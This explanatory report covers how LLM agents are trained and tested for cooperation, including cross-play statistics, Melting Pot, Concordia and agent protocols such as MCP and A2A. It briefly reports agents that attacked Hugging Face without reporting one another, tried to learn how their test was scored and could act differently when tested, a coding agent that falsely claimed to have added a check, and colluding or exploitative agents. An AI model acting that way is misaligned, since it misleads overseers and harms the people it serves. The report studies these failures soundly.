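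After training, the agents keep their belief networks and no longer need the critic. Chen and colleagues compared BCMAAC with a single agent trained in a similar way and with a pair trained with a critic but no belief network. Two of the tasks are set in Minecraft, two involve web research and two involve tools. The web scores measure how closely answers matched the correct ones, and the other scores are success rates.

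| Task | Test cases | Trained single agent | Pair with critic | BCMAAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering resources | 7 | 70.1% | 78.4% | 92.8% |
| Building a bridge from both ends | 3 | 30.1% | 80.6% | 94.4% |
| Research across languages | 30 | 51.9% | 45.1% | 53.2% |
| Research across sources | 15 | 19.7% | 47.6% | 58.5% |
| Operating a simulated phone | 15 | 55.8% | 59.2% | 77.5% |
| Managing files | 13 | 66.9% | 58.9% | 73.0% |

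BCMAAC outperformed the ordinary pair by 8 to 18 percentage points on every task. It barely outperformed a single agent in research across languages. In file management, the ordinary pair did worse than the single agent, which could read and change files without passing messages.

Untrained agents gained little from working in groups, and in file management they did worse. One agent working alone succeeded 53.8% of the time, while two agents succeeded 25.3% of the time when they worked in parallel and 4.6% in sequence.

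The sizes of these gains are uncertain because each task had only three to thirty test cases. Training also needs a record of facts hidden from the agents, which a game or simulated phone can supply but a real project often can't. All six tasks had only two agents, with roles designed to complement each other. Chen and colleagues say the framework could handle more, but in a larger group each agent has more partners to predict and the shared reward is noisier.

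### Learning with partners that have their own goals

Ana's and Ben's assistants do not share a reward, so neither method would apply directly to their conflict over listing free hours. One approach for such cases is opponent shaping, in which an agent accounts for how its behaviour will change what its partner learns. Foerster and others introduced an early version, learning with opponent-learning awareness, in 2018.

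Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the settings that determine the two agents' policies. An ordinary learner looks for the $\theta_1$ that maximises its own value $V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2)$, treating the partner as fixed. A shaping agent instead maximises

$$V_1\big(\theta_1,\ \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2(\theta_1)\big)$$

where $\Delta\theta_2$ is the change that the partner will make in response. In Ana and Ben's scheduling game, suppose Ben's assistant currently lists every free hour and then learns its best response.

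| Policy of Ana's assistant | Points per meeting now | Points per meeting after Ben's assistant has learned |
|---|---|---|
| Always list everything | 3 | 0 |
| Always hide hours | 5 | 1 |
| Copy what Ben's assistant did last time | 3 | 3 |

An ordinary learner hides hours because this brings a reward of 5 now, but it ends up with 1. A shaping agent copies its partner, which makes honesty the partner's best response if the chance that they meet again is at least two-thirds.

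An agent can also use shaping to exploit a partner, so one that is skilled at influencing how others learn may be a bad partner. Suppose Ana's assistant always hides hours after Ben's has done so, and hides them 40% of the time even after Ben's has been honest. If the meetings continue for long enough, Ben's assistant still does best by always being honest, but it averages 1.8 points while Ana's averages 3.8.

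Another approach is to train an agent with many kinds of partner, as in fictitious co-play, which was used to train cooking agents. Suppose Ana's assistant meets three kinds equally often: one that always lists everything, one that always hides hours and one that copies. Over many meetings, always hiding hours averages 2.33 points, and so does copying. An assistant that works out which kind it has met can average 3, but only by exploiting the partner that always lists everything. An agent trained this way therefore learns to adapt, but not to be fair. Liu and colleagues trained fixed pairs, as did Chen and colleagues, so their agents did not get this practice.

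### OpenAI's group training

OpenAI has the largest known effort to train agents to cooperate. Its earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone and worked poorly with other agents. Noam Brown discussed the effort in a podcast interview with Patel (*Noam Brown*, 17 September 2026). OpenAI gives models trained in groups tools for sending messages and goals to achieve together. In another interview, reported by Understanding AI, Brown called multi-agent behaviour "a very difficult thing to train."

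According to a Chinese translation and summary by 林 (2026), *OpenAI 刚把多 Agent 做成产品，o1 奠基人却说：1 万个 Agent 解出世界级难题，多 Agent 贡献不到 10%*, agents that work under an orchestrator usually cannot talk to one another. An agent with a question must either stop and ask the orchestrator or make an assumption. OpenAI instead gives its agents a few basic tools and lets them organise themselves. An agent can message another at any time, and the message goes straight into the recipient's context.

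Patel observed that hierarchies had appeared among the agents, including something like middle managers. Brown replied that the agents developed this arrangement themselves, although OpenAI gives them some guidance on sensible communication and the models have also learned about organisations from human writing. Brown said that OpenAI deliberately trained the agents to be highly cooperative and, in effect, fully aligned with each other.

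Rewarding joint success can leave agents with no incentive to report one another. Patel asked why no agent reported the others during the attack on Hugging Face. Brown answered that reporting them would have earned no reward and would have interfered with earning one. He blamed a badly specified reward and a misaligned model, and did not think the use of many agents was the main problem.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the reward, how it assigns credit, how many agents train together or whether their partners include other companies' models. It also hasn't published a comparison of the same model with and without group training, so outsiders can't tell how much the training contributed. Understanding AI notes that Brown mainly credited more general and powerful models and did not say what else had changed.

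### Does cooperation come with general capability?

Brown once thought that an agent needed a separate component to model other agents. He told Latent Space that he now thinks models come to understand others' motives without one once they are capable enough. On this view, a developer needs a strong general model and has to give it some practice in groups. The opposing view is that cooperation is a separate ability, which a model can lack however well it reasons. There is earlier evidence for both views.

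| Cooperation rose with capability | Cooperation did not rise with capability |
|---|---|
| Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 solved about 85% of hidden-profile problems, and groups on other models 17% to 36% | When sharing cost nothing, o3 agents completed 17% of the possible tasks, and the weaker o3-mini completed 50% |
| Mythos 5 agents with conflicting orders reached a truce in 98% of runs, while most runs with the oldest models ended by force or never settled | With unfamiliar partners, GPT-5.6 Sol made the safe move in at most 11% of games, and its predecessor GPT-5.2 in about 75% |
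| Two copies of GPT-5 did almost perfectly in the maze game | Many other models that solved mazes alone did much worse with a copy of themselves |

The results in the left column support Brown's view less than they seem to. Developers change a model's training and its general ability at the same time, and Anthropic may have trained Mythos 5 to work in groups. All three results also come from copies of one model.

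In BCMAAC, explicitly predicting the task and the partner improved results, which is some evidence against relying on the general model alone. But Brown's claim is about models that are capable enough. The model in BCMAAC had no success in Minecraft before training, and a much stronger model may not need these explicit predictions.

Part of the dispute comes from treating cooperation as a single ability. General capability probably helps an agent notice what its partner lacks or combine two halves of a map. Even a very capable agent cannot deduce which of two equally good codes a stranger uses, though capability can help it recognise that it doesn't know and choose a safer move. General capability also doesn't make an agent willing to share, since that depends on what its training rewarded. Group training can change this willingness, but an agent trained only with copies of itself may learn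 to help only copies.

### From copies to strangers

The coding pairs show how this could happen. The main agent never saw the helper function, so it had to guess what the function would do. Training the two together improved these guesses. Suppose one helper has learned to return a list of prime numbers and another, from a separate training run, has learned to return only how many there are. Each helper works with its own partner, but swapping the helpers could break both programs even though all four agents write good code. BCMAAC's belief network could have the same problem, because it learns to predict one particular partner.

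OpenAI's agents can ask each other questions, so they should depend less on such guesses. They also coordinated in groups of thousands, which can't be explained by a code that only two agents know. But most of them ran on the same model and had the same habits, so their success doesn't show that they would work well with another company's agents.

They might also be too trusting. An agent that has learned to treat incoming messages as help from a teammate could follow a stranger's message even when doing so goes against its own user's interests. Understanding AI raises this possibility but has no data on it. If Ana's assistant trained only with copies of itself, it might give Ben's assistant her private appointments because every request in training had come from a teammate with a good reason to ask.

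## Testing whether an agent cooperates

A developer who tests Ana's assistant only with copies of itself may never notice that it is too trusting, because the copies don't abuse what they learn. A test with Ben's assistant might reveal the problem, but a bad score would be hard to interpret, because Ana's assistant might be poor at scheduling, poor at finding out what it doesn't know, or incompatible with this one partner. To find the cause, a developer can start with an easy version of the task and add one difficulty at a time.

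### Adding one difficulty at a time

| Step | Set-up | What a lower score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One agent sees both calendars and writes both entries | Weak scheduling |
| 2 | One agent writes both entries but has to ask a simple program for Ben's free hours | Trouble getting missing information |
| 3 | Two copies both see both calendars, and each writes one entry | Trouble making decisions that match |
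| 4 | Two copies each see one calendar and write one entry | Trouble handling both difficulties together |
| 5 | Assistants running on different models work together, in both roles | Reliance on habits that copies share |
| 6 | The partners are people, or agents that the developer has not used before | Reliance on partners the developer knew |
| 7 | Ana and Ben want different hours | Giving in too easily, or refusing fair offers |
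| 8 | Some messages arrive late, go missing or contain false claims | Too much trust, or too little |

Step 1 is the solo baseline for steps 2 and 3. Suppose the success rates in the first four steps are 95%, 85%, 90% and 60%. Splitting the information lowers the rate by 10 points and splitting the decisions lowers it by 5. Doing both lowers it by 35, which is 20 more than the separate drops added together, perhaps because neither agent can check the other's entry against a calendar it has never seen. A developer who ran only steps 1 and 4 would see the 35-point drop but couldn't tell whether it came from splitting the information, splitting the decisions or combining the two.

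*The Collaboration Gap* and CooperBench both have good solo baselines, but they split the information and the work at the same time. Yadav and colleagues separated two causes differently, by having a program make all the requests or give all the replies.

### What else could explain a difference

Two agents usually produce more text than one. If each agent in a pair can use 10,000 tokens, the solo agent should be run once with 10,000 and once with 20,000. If the pair beats the solo agent only at 10,000, its advantage may come from the extra tokens.

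The solo agent also has to read everything in one long context, while each team member reads less, so a team could do better even if its messages were useless. Researchers can check for this by padding each team member's context with irrelevant text until it is as long as the solo agent's, although the padding may be more distracting than the real material.

Prompts are harder to equalise, because a team's prompt has to explain the partners and the messages. Small changes in wording can also change behaviour. For example, GPT models played Cat & Dog more safely after the light's settings were renamed red and blue. A tester should therefore try several prompts with the same meaning and include the spread in their results as part of the uncertainty.

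Language models make mistakes when they grade results. They aren't needed for checks that an ordinary program can do, such as whether two calendar entries match. For results that only a reader can judge, people should grade a sample without knowing which system produced each result, and the tester should report how often their grades match the language model's.

### Reading a cross-play table

Suppose three firms each make a scheduling assistant, called A, B and C. Each pairing tries to arrange ten meetings, and the table shows how many it arranged.

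| Sends the invitation | A answers | B answers | C answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| B | 6 | 9 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 10 |

The diagonal holds the self-play scores, which average 9. The other six cells average 4. Averaging all nine gives 5.7, which overstates how well the assistants do with strangers.

The cross-play average of 4 also combines very different results for each pair. Over both roles, A and B average 7 together, A and C average 4, and B and C average only 1, so people whose assistants are B and C will hardly ever meet. A has the lowest self-play score and C the highest, but A has the best average with the other two agents, 5.5, and C has the worst, 2.5.

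A low cross-play score can also mean that one partner is weak. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) tested this in the card game Hanabi and reports average self-play scores of 14.9 for Grok 3 Mini and 11.3 for o4-mini. Teams with one Grok 3 Mini agent and one to four o4-mini agents scored between the two, as expected if the agents were compatible but differed in skill. The evidence is preliminary because it covers only this pair of models.

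A tester can allow for differences in skill by comparing each pairing with the average of the two self-play scores:

$$G(i,j) = \frac{J(i,i) + J(j,j)}{2} - J(i,j)$$

In the example, the gap is 1.5 for A and B, 5 for A and C, and 8.5 for B and C. All three assistants schedule well with their own copies, so weak scheduling doesn't explain the last two gaps.

The task also affects the results. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) placed each agent in both roles on two layouts, and the results depended on both the partner and the layout.

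### How many runs are enough

Ten attempts per cell are too few for most of the comparisons in the table. A and B arranged eight meetings when A sent the invitation and six when B did, but a difference of this size could easily be luck. Even the 0 is uncertain, because a pair that succeeds 26% of the time would fail all ten attempts in about one test in twenty.

To detect a true difference $d$ between two averages, each side needs roughly

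$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,(\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2)}{d^2}$$

runs, where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the standard deviations of single runs. With this many runs, a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time will detect the difference 80% of the time. For a success rate $p$, $\sigma^2$ is $p(1-p)$.

| True success rates | Approximate attempts needed for each |
|---|---|
| 90% and 50% | 17 |
| 80% and 60% | 78 |
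| 70% and 60% | 353 |
| 65% and 60% | 1,466 |

Average scores are especially noisy in games with large wins and losses. Hayler and colleagues played ten games of Cat & Dog for each pairing. A pair that always uses the light and guesses at random has a true average of 0, but about one such pair in 18 will average 6 or more over ten games and seem to beat the safe score of 5. Hayler and colleagues got more reliable estimates of single decisions by asking a model to move 100 times from the same position.

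More runs with the same partners don't show how an agent will do with other partners. Suppose an assistant's true score varies between partners with a standard deviation of 3 meetings out of ten. After tests with two partners, the estimate of its average score across all possible partners is uncertain by about $3/\sqrt{2}$, or 2.1 meetings, however many times it is tested with each one. With 20 partners, the uncertainty falls to about 0.7 meetings.

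The same applies to claims about models in general. Yadav and colleagues found a correlation of 0.16 between capability and cooperation across only eight models. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the true correlation could be strongly negative or strongly positive.

### Melting Pot: a familiar game with unfamiliar players

Researchers built tests with unfamiliar partners before LLM agents became common. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced more than 80 such tests, based on 21 games for two to sixteen players. Each test combines a game, called the substrate, with a background population of players trained separately. The agents being tested can practise the game beforehand, but they meet the background players only in the test. Because the agents already know the game, the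 test isolates how well they deal with unfamiliar players (*Melting Pot 2.0*, 2022).

Leibo and colleagues compare the problem to that of a firm making self-driving cars. The firm can't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. Melting Pot therefore has three modes:

- Visitor: the tested agents are a minority and may have to follow the others' conventions.
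- Resident: the tested agents are the majority and have to keep cooperating when a few strangers join.
- Universalisation: all players are copies of one tested agent.

The score in the first two modes is the average reward of the tested agents,

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i R_i$$

where $R_i$ is player $i$'s expected reward, $c_i$ is 1 for a tested agent and 0 for a background player, and $m$ is the number of tested agents.

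Leibo and colleagues trained agents by three methods. With each method, they also trained "prosocial" agents, which shared their rewards. In two of the coordination games, prosocial agents trained by two of the methods did about as well in training as the selfish ones but scored closer to random in the tests. They had learned only to cooperate, so defectors exploited them. But in a game where players have to clean a river so that berries can grow, only the prosocial agents did significantly better than random.

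The universalisation mode revealed a different weakness. In a game about chemical reactions, one group of agents did well together, but copies of a single member did badly because each member had specialised and relied on the others to do the rest. Testing an agent with copies of itself can therefore make it look worse as well as better.

Leibo and colleagues also found that the background players usually earned more alongside prosocial agents, even though the prosocial agents tended to score worse. If Ana's assistant lets Ben's assistant exploit it, Ana will do badly and Ben will do well, so a tester needs both of their results to judge her assistant.

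### The Concordia contest

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 contest that applied this design to LLM agents. Twenty-five teams submitted agents. All ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so the teams competed on the software around the model, such as memory and prompts.

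In the five settings, friends chose a pub, merchants haggled over fruit, workers decided whether to strike, villages negotiated an alliance, and reality show contestants played social dilemmas. The teams practised on public versions, and the organisers then tested the agents in 14 unseen scenarios, with visitor and resident modes. The agents described what they wanted to do in ordinary language, a game master decided what happened, and a language model scored the outcome.

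The agents averaged 0.426 on a scale where 0 is each scenario's lowest possible score and 1 is its highest. Only five did significantly better than a baseline called the rational agent. The expected score was 10 to 20 percentage points lower when a scenario required agents to persuade, negotiate, coordinate, follow conventions or discourage antisocial behaviour. The organisers had labelled the scenarios with these requirements before the contest, so they could not fit the labels to the results.

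Several teams said their agents had scored much higher on the public scenarios. The agents may have been fitted too closely to those scenarios, which a test without unseen scenarios would not have revealed. But the model sometimes produced meaningless output, so the low average is a poor guide to what LLM agents could do in 2024, and a worse guide to what current models can do.

The final shows how easily a ranking can change. The organisers ranked agents by Elo, a rating system from chess, and had six of them play each other in the final. Before the final, the leading agent was rated 1588 and the fourth-placed agent 1564. In the final, the leader came last by Elo and the fourth-placed agent won. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 24 points means winning about 53% of comparisons, so the first ranking barely distinguished the two. Three other ranking methods put the former leader fourth in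 the final but agreed on the top three.

### Measuring how a team cooperates

A final score doesn't show whether agents helped each other or succeeded separately. *COOP²* (Yang, Nourzad and colleagues, 2026), a framework first called EmCoop, therefore also records the process that led to the score. In its main test, teams of three or six agents collect resources and make tools. To collect valuable resources, agents need better tools, and several of them must stand close by and collect at the same moment. The agents have limited time, so thinking and talking leave less of it for acting.

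Yang and colleagues count plans, messages and interruptions, and measure the time spent on decisions. They also record how far each attempt fell short of what the task required in position, timing and tools. The shortfall for one requirement is

$$v = 1 - \min(s, 1)$$

where $s$ measures how far the agents met it. If a resource needs three agents and two are close enough, counting $s$ as two-thirds gives a shortfall of one-third.

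The averages for six agents running on GPT-5.4 show why process and result have to be read together.

| | No messages | A leader directs the others | Agents speak in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 691 | 230 | 35 |
| Game steps completed | 68 | 46 | 21 |
| Messages | 0 | 58 | 37 |
| Shortfall in position | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Shortfall in tools | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The agents that spoke in turn met the requirements best but had the lowest scores. Their discussions used up time, and they tended to follow earlier speakers instead of moving on to more valuable resources. Their shortfalls may also have been low because they attempted easier tasks, since Yang and colleagues measure shortfalls only for tasks that agents try. The weaker GPT-5.4-mini had smaller shortfalls in position than GPT-5.4, probably because it spent much of its time collecting wood.

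These results don't show whether a team is better than one agent, since even the runs without messages used several agents. They also don't show that communication is generally harmful. *MECoBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that communication was essential to the gains from collaboration in visual tasks, and that the best way to collaborate depended on the team's size and the model's capability.

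Some of the score differences in COOP² are also too uncertain to interpret. Yang and colleagues report that, without messages, three GPT-5.4 agents scored 809 and six scored 691, about 15% lower. But they ran each setting only five times, and the standard deviations were 406 and 304. By the formula above, confirming a difference of this size would take about 145 runs of each setting. The drop from 809 to 267 when three agents had a leader is more convincing, because it is about 2.7 times its standard error.

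Process measures can also help agents while they work. Yang and colleagues built a repair system that predicts when a plan will miss a requirement and lets the affected agents talk before they act. In one run, the agents then switched from collecting wood to making tools.

### What a good score can hide

Small games make the causes of failure easier to find, but agents that succeed in them may still fail at real work. Hayler and colleagues call good results in their nine games necessary but not sufficient for reliable coordination in the real world. Realistic tasks show how much a problem matters, but they make it harder to diagnose, because a failed software project may have a dozen causes. Developers therefore need both kinds of test.

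New models can quickly make a benchmark too easy, as GPT-5 did with the small maze games. Leibo and colleagues suggest adding newer agents to the background population, which makes the test harder without a new game. But this changes what a score means, so testers should keep some of the old partners for comparison.

An agent may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. It may know the textbook answer to the prisoner's dilemma, or cooperate because the prompt says that someone is measuring cooperation. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to find out how their test was scored. A tester can place the same decision in an obvious test and in ordinary-looking work, then compare the results. If the agent behaves the same way in both, its behaviour is less likely to be explained by recognising a test, although it may have recognised both as tests.

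Some scores reward the wrong behaviour. In the pricing game, a test that counted only the sellers' profit would give colluding sellers a higher score for cooperation. A test that counted only the meetings arranged would reward an assistant that accepts every proposal, even if all the times suit the other side. The tester should record what each party gains or loses, including outsiders, and include some partners that no sensible agent would keep cooperating with. The Concordia organisers included some uncooperative populations for this reason.

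### The minimum a claim should report

The evidence needed depends on the claim. A firm that runs only copies of one model can do without a cross-play table if it limits its claim to those copies. A claim that an agent cooperates well with unfamiliar partners should come with at least these results:

- the solo baseline, with one agent's token budget and with the whole team's
- scores with the information split, with the work split, and with both split
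- a cross-play table covering both roles, with self-play kept separate and the worst pairing identified
- results with people and with agents that the developer had not used before, including how many of each took part
- the gains and losses of each party and of outsiders, including when a partner lies or exploits the agent
- the number of runs and tasks, with confidence intervals
- the model versions, reasoning settings and prompts, and how often any language-model grader agreed with people

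## Why no method has become standard

Most developers now connect agents to tools in the same way, and many have adopted a common format for passing tasks between agents. They have no comparable agreement on how connected agents should cooperate. Neglect, which researchers often blame, explains only some parts of the problem.

### How neglected is the problem?

Many researchers have studied teams of LLM agents. An early survey, *Large Language Model based Multi-Agents* (2024), charted the rising number of papers on them. *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025) classified about 110 papers that test such teams. In most of these papers, each agent saw only part of the situation, so researchers have studied divided information too.

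Researchers have paid less attention to agents that work out for themselves how to cooperate. La Malfa and colleagues found that developers usually script each agent's role and rely on an orchestrator or a fixed workflow to coordinate the team. In some systems the agents only vote, which they could do without exchanging messages. According to *The Collaboration Gap*, most studies also use copies of one model or a narrow selection of models. Hayler and colleagues write that research on LLM coordination often relies on specialised software that independent developers are unlikely to share.

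Research on people is similarly lopsided, with many studies of people working with generative AI (Vaccaro and colleagues drew on 420 papers) but few that put real people in a group with several agents. Work on agents with separate owners is also recent. Tewolde presents CoopEval, which appeared in 2026, as the start of a science of comparing cooperation mechanisms.

These researchers are all describing their own topics, so they have a reason to stress how little others have done. *The Collaboration Gap* claims that the literature "lacks empirical studies" of agents that collaborate without a fixed protocol. It would be fairer to call the literature thin, since *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* cites several earlier studies of LLM agents in cooperative tasks, including some in which teammates changed their behaviour. There doesn't seem to be a published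 comparison of how many papers or how much funding go to orchestrated teams and to unfamiliar partners, so the size of the imbalance is a guess.

Existing papers are hard to compare, so more of them would not by themselves produce a standard method. Hao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe the research as fragmented and lacking a unifying theory. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls for strong baselines and equal budgets before anyone credits a team's success to collective intelligence.

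Cooperation remains difficult even for teams of copies of the same agent, the best-studied case. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro at high effort, scored 18.1% on the easy level, and language models averaged 6.2% on the hard level. On the part of the hard level that measures coordination, Gemini scored 17.5%, about the same as agents that had trained in that environment for a billion steps.

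### What older research supplied

La Malfa and colleagues' main complaint is that LLM researchers have ignored decades of relevant work. Distributed AI, the study of groups of programs that solve problems together, began in the mid-1970s. One of its best-known methods is the contract net, which Reid Smith described in 1980. An agent with a task announces it, other agents reply with bids, and the first agent awards the task to the best bidder. The winner can announce parts of the task in turn, so no agent is permanently in charge. If Ana's assistant needed a room for six people on Thursday, it could announce this, and each building's agent could bid by offering its available rooms.

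The method works well if the agents share a goal and describe their abilities accurately. But a building agent that earns money from each booking has a reason to exaggerate its abilities, and an LLM agent may misjudge its own even when it has nothing to gain.

Researchers also designed languages for agents, notably KQML in the 1990s and its successor FIPA-ACL, which became a standard in 2002. Both label each message with its purpose, such as informing or requesting. Under FIPA-ACL's formal rules, an agent may inform another only of what it believes. A message can also name its ontology, a formal dictionary of terms and the relations between them. If both assistants used an ontology in which "morning" ends at noon, neither would count a 12:30 meeting as a morning one.

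*A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) gives two reasons why FIPA-ACL failed. Its formal ontologies took a lot of work to use, and naming an ontology in a message didn't help an agent that lacked it, because the language had no procedure for translating between ontologies. The language also required agents to be honest, but the receiver of a message cannot inspect what the sender believes.

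LLM agents can usually interpret a message without a shared dictionary, which removes much of the work of creating one. But *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025) points out that the meaning depends on each model's interpretation, which outsiders cannot verify. Two models may interpret "early next week" differently, and the difference may go undetected. A model may also respond differently to the same message sent twice, even at settings meant to prevent this.

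According to *The Collaboration Gap*, Bowling and McCracken introduced the problem of working with unfamiliar partners in 2005, and Stone and others formally defined ad hoc teamwork in 2010. One common approach is to list the types of teammate an agent might meet and have the agent work out which type it is facing. Ana's assistant could do this with partners that always pick the earliest or the latest free hour. But a new firm's assistant may fit none of the listed types, or may change its behaviour when its maker updates the model.

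Other old solutions still apply. La Malfa and colleagues describe an agent that receives new data before it has finished with the last batch. The usual remedies are to store the new data or tell the sender to wait. Most teams of LLM agents avoid this problem because their agents either work strictly in turn or work in parallel without interacting. Agents that can message each other at any moment, as OpenAI's can, need such a remedy.

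In December 2020, before LLM agents were common, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues published the research agenda *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. It divides the abilities needed for cooperation into understanding other agents, communicating with them, making credible commitments, and building institutions such as norms and reputation systems. Language models have since made communication much easier, and current agent standards also deal mainly with communication.

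### What MCP and A2A settle

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to connect agents to tools and data. Google introduced Agent2Agent (A2A) in April 2025 to connect agents to each other. Both now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), which the Linux Foundation hosts. A2A moved to the AAIF on 17 August 2026, according to the AAIF's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026).

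The latest version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) came out on 28 July 2026, and the project reports nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). An MCP server lists its tools and the inputs they need, and an agent sends structured requests to use them. If a tool needs a confirmation or a missing detail, the server replies that it requires input, and the agent repeats the request with the answer attached.

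The first stable version of A2A, v1.0, dates from March 2026. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains how it works. Suppose Ana's assistant uses it to arrange a meeting with Ben. It fetches the agent card of Ben's assistant from a fixed address on his firm's website. The card states what the agent can do, how to reach it and how to log in. Ana's assistant then sends a message, and Ben's assistant opens a task with its own ID. The task can pause while Ben's assistant asks whether the proposed hour is in London or New York time. The task ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected, and Ben's assistant returns any output, such as a calendar invitation, with it.

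A2A keeps the model, memory and plans of Ben's assistant hidden from Ana's. This makes the protocol acceptable to rival firms, but it also leaves a lot unsettled.

| Question | What the standards provide | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| What can the other side do? | Agent cards in A2A, lists of tools in MCP | Whether the description is accurate |
| How does an agent ask for something? | A message format | Whether both sides interpret the request the same way |
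| Is the work finished? | Task states in A2A | Whether the result is correct |
| Who is on the other side? | Signed cards in A2A, access checks in both | Whether that agent is honest and competent |
| What if it breaks a promise? | Error messages for technical faults | Penalties, compensation and appeals |

The "completed" state of an A2A task is only a claim by the agent that did the work. The coding agent that said it had added a check, when it had not, could also have marked an A2A task as completed.

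*Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compares the specifications of 18 agent protocols. Most define how messages travel and what format they take, but few help agents clarify a request, keep track of shared context or verify a result. The paper credits A2A with explicit support for clarification and context and partial support for verification, but gives MCP no credit for any of the three. MCP's rating on clarification seems harsh, because the protocol already let a server ask the user for missing details before the July version.

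The server still has to detect that something is missing. In Yuan and colleagues' example, an agent receives the instruction "Book a flight to Springfield". The message passes every format check but doesn't specify whether the destination is in Illinois or Massachusetts. Developers handle such cases in their own prompts and software, so an agent from another firm won't have the same fixes.

Some gaps are narrowing. Google Cloud and PayPal are extending A2A with the Agent Payments Protocol, a protocol for authorising payments between shopping and merchant agents.

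### How far a fixed protocol can go

There are strong practical reasons to adopt a common protocol. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that engineers previously had to write new code for each pair of frameworks whose agents worked together. Connecting every pair among twenty frameworks this way would take 190 pieces of code, while a common protocol would require only twenty adapters, one per framework. La Malfa and colleagues add that ordinary language is an inefficient and ambiguous way for agents to communicate. GenCoord's short coded plans support their point about efficiency.

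*The Collaboration Gap* argues that no one can define a protocol in advance for every situation agents will meet, or enforce one on agents that have different owners.

A protocol that covers only some situations can still be useful. A2A reduces how often agents have to improvise, though it doesn't make them better at improvising. Its messages can contain ordinary text, so agents can converse when the fixed fields don't cover what they need to say. But they then face the same difficulty as the agents in the maze games, which could have exchanged their mismatched coordinates through A2A without causing an error.

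How much the objection about enforcement matters depends on what the protocol requires. Nobody makes firms adopt a message format, yet more than 150 organisations, including direct competitors, support A2A. A firm whose agents use a different format loses potential partners, so it has a reason to adopt the common one. A rule that assistants must list every free hour would be different, because a firm could gain by breaking it.

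### Possible causes of slow progress

There is good evidence that developers have mostly trained and tested language models individually. La Malfa and colleagues say that most models are fine-tuned as single agents, and *The Collaboration Gap* notes that most benchmarks measure static reasoning. Commercial incentives may reinforce this. Anthropic observes that agents already work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, exchanging well-defined requests and answers. A firm that owns all the agents in a system can often manage with an orchestrator, so it may see little reason to fund research on agents that cooperate as peers. That inference about funding is conjecture, and OpenAI's group training shows that at least one large developer now sees a reason.

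Cost is another documented obstacle. The researchers behind *The Collaboration Gap* warn that repeating their study would probably be too expensive for many laboratories. Long conversations are costly because the model has to process all the earlier messages at every turn. If a conversation has $T$ messages of $K$ tokens each, the total input from earlier messages is

$$\frac{K\,T(T-1)}{2}$$

tokens. Fifty messages of 200 tokens come to 245,000 tokens of input, and a conversation twice as long needs about four times as much.

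Testing agents with unfamiliar partners multiplies the cost. The study ran 3,200 conversations between copies of the same model, 100 for each of its 32 models. Pairing different models gives 992 combinations, counting who speaks first, so even 50 conversations for each would have added 49,600. The researchers therefore tested only selected pairings. Cost better explains why there are few academic studies than why companies that can afford to run thousands of agents haven't produced a method.

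The lack of a single owner is harder to assess as a cause. Tewolde notes that whoever designs a platform may have little control over the goals of the agents that meet there. The observation is sound, but the idea that this has slowed research is conjecture. It could do so if Ana's firm had to pay to make its assistant a better partner while Ben's firm shared the benefit for free, because each firm would then wait for the other to pay. Competitors can overcome this problem when each gains directly from taking part, as they did with A2A.

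The most speculative explanation is that companies have useful methods they haven't published. OpenAI has not published how it trains agents in groups, and Anthropic's account of how its agents behave together does not describe how the company trained them. One of these companies may have a method that others would adopt if they could examine it, or it may only have capable models with a lot of practice. There is no direct evidence that secrecy has held other researchers back.

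Experiments give more support to a simpler explanation, that the best method depends on the task. Hayler and colleagues' written principles protected agents in a single round of Cat & Dog but made them too cautious when partners had time to learn each other's code. A developer would want those principles for an agent that meets a stranger once, but not for two agents that work together every day.
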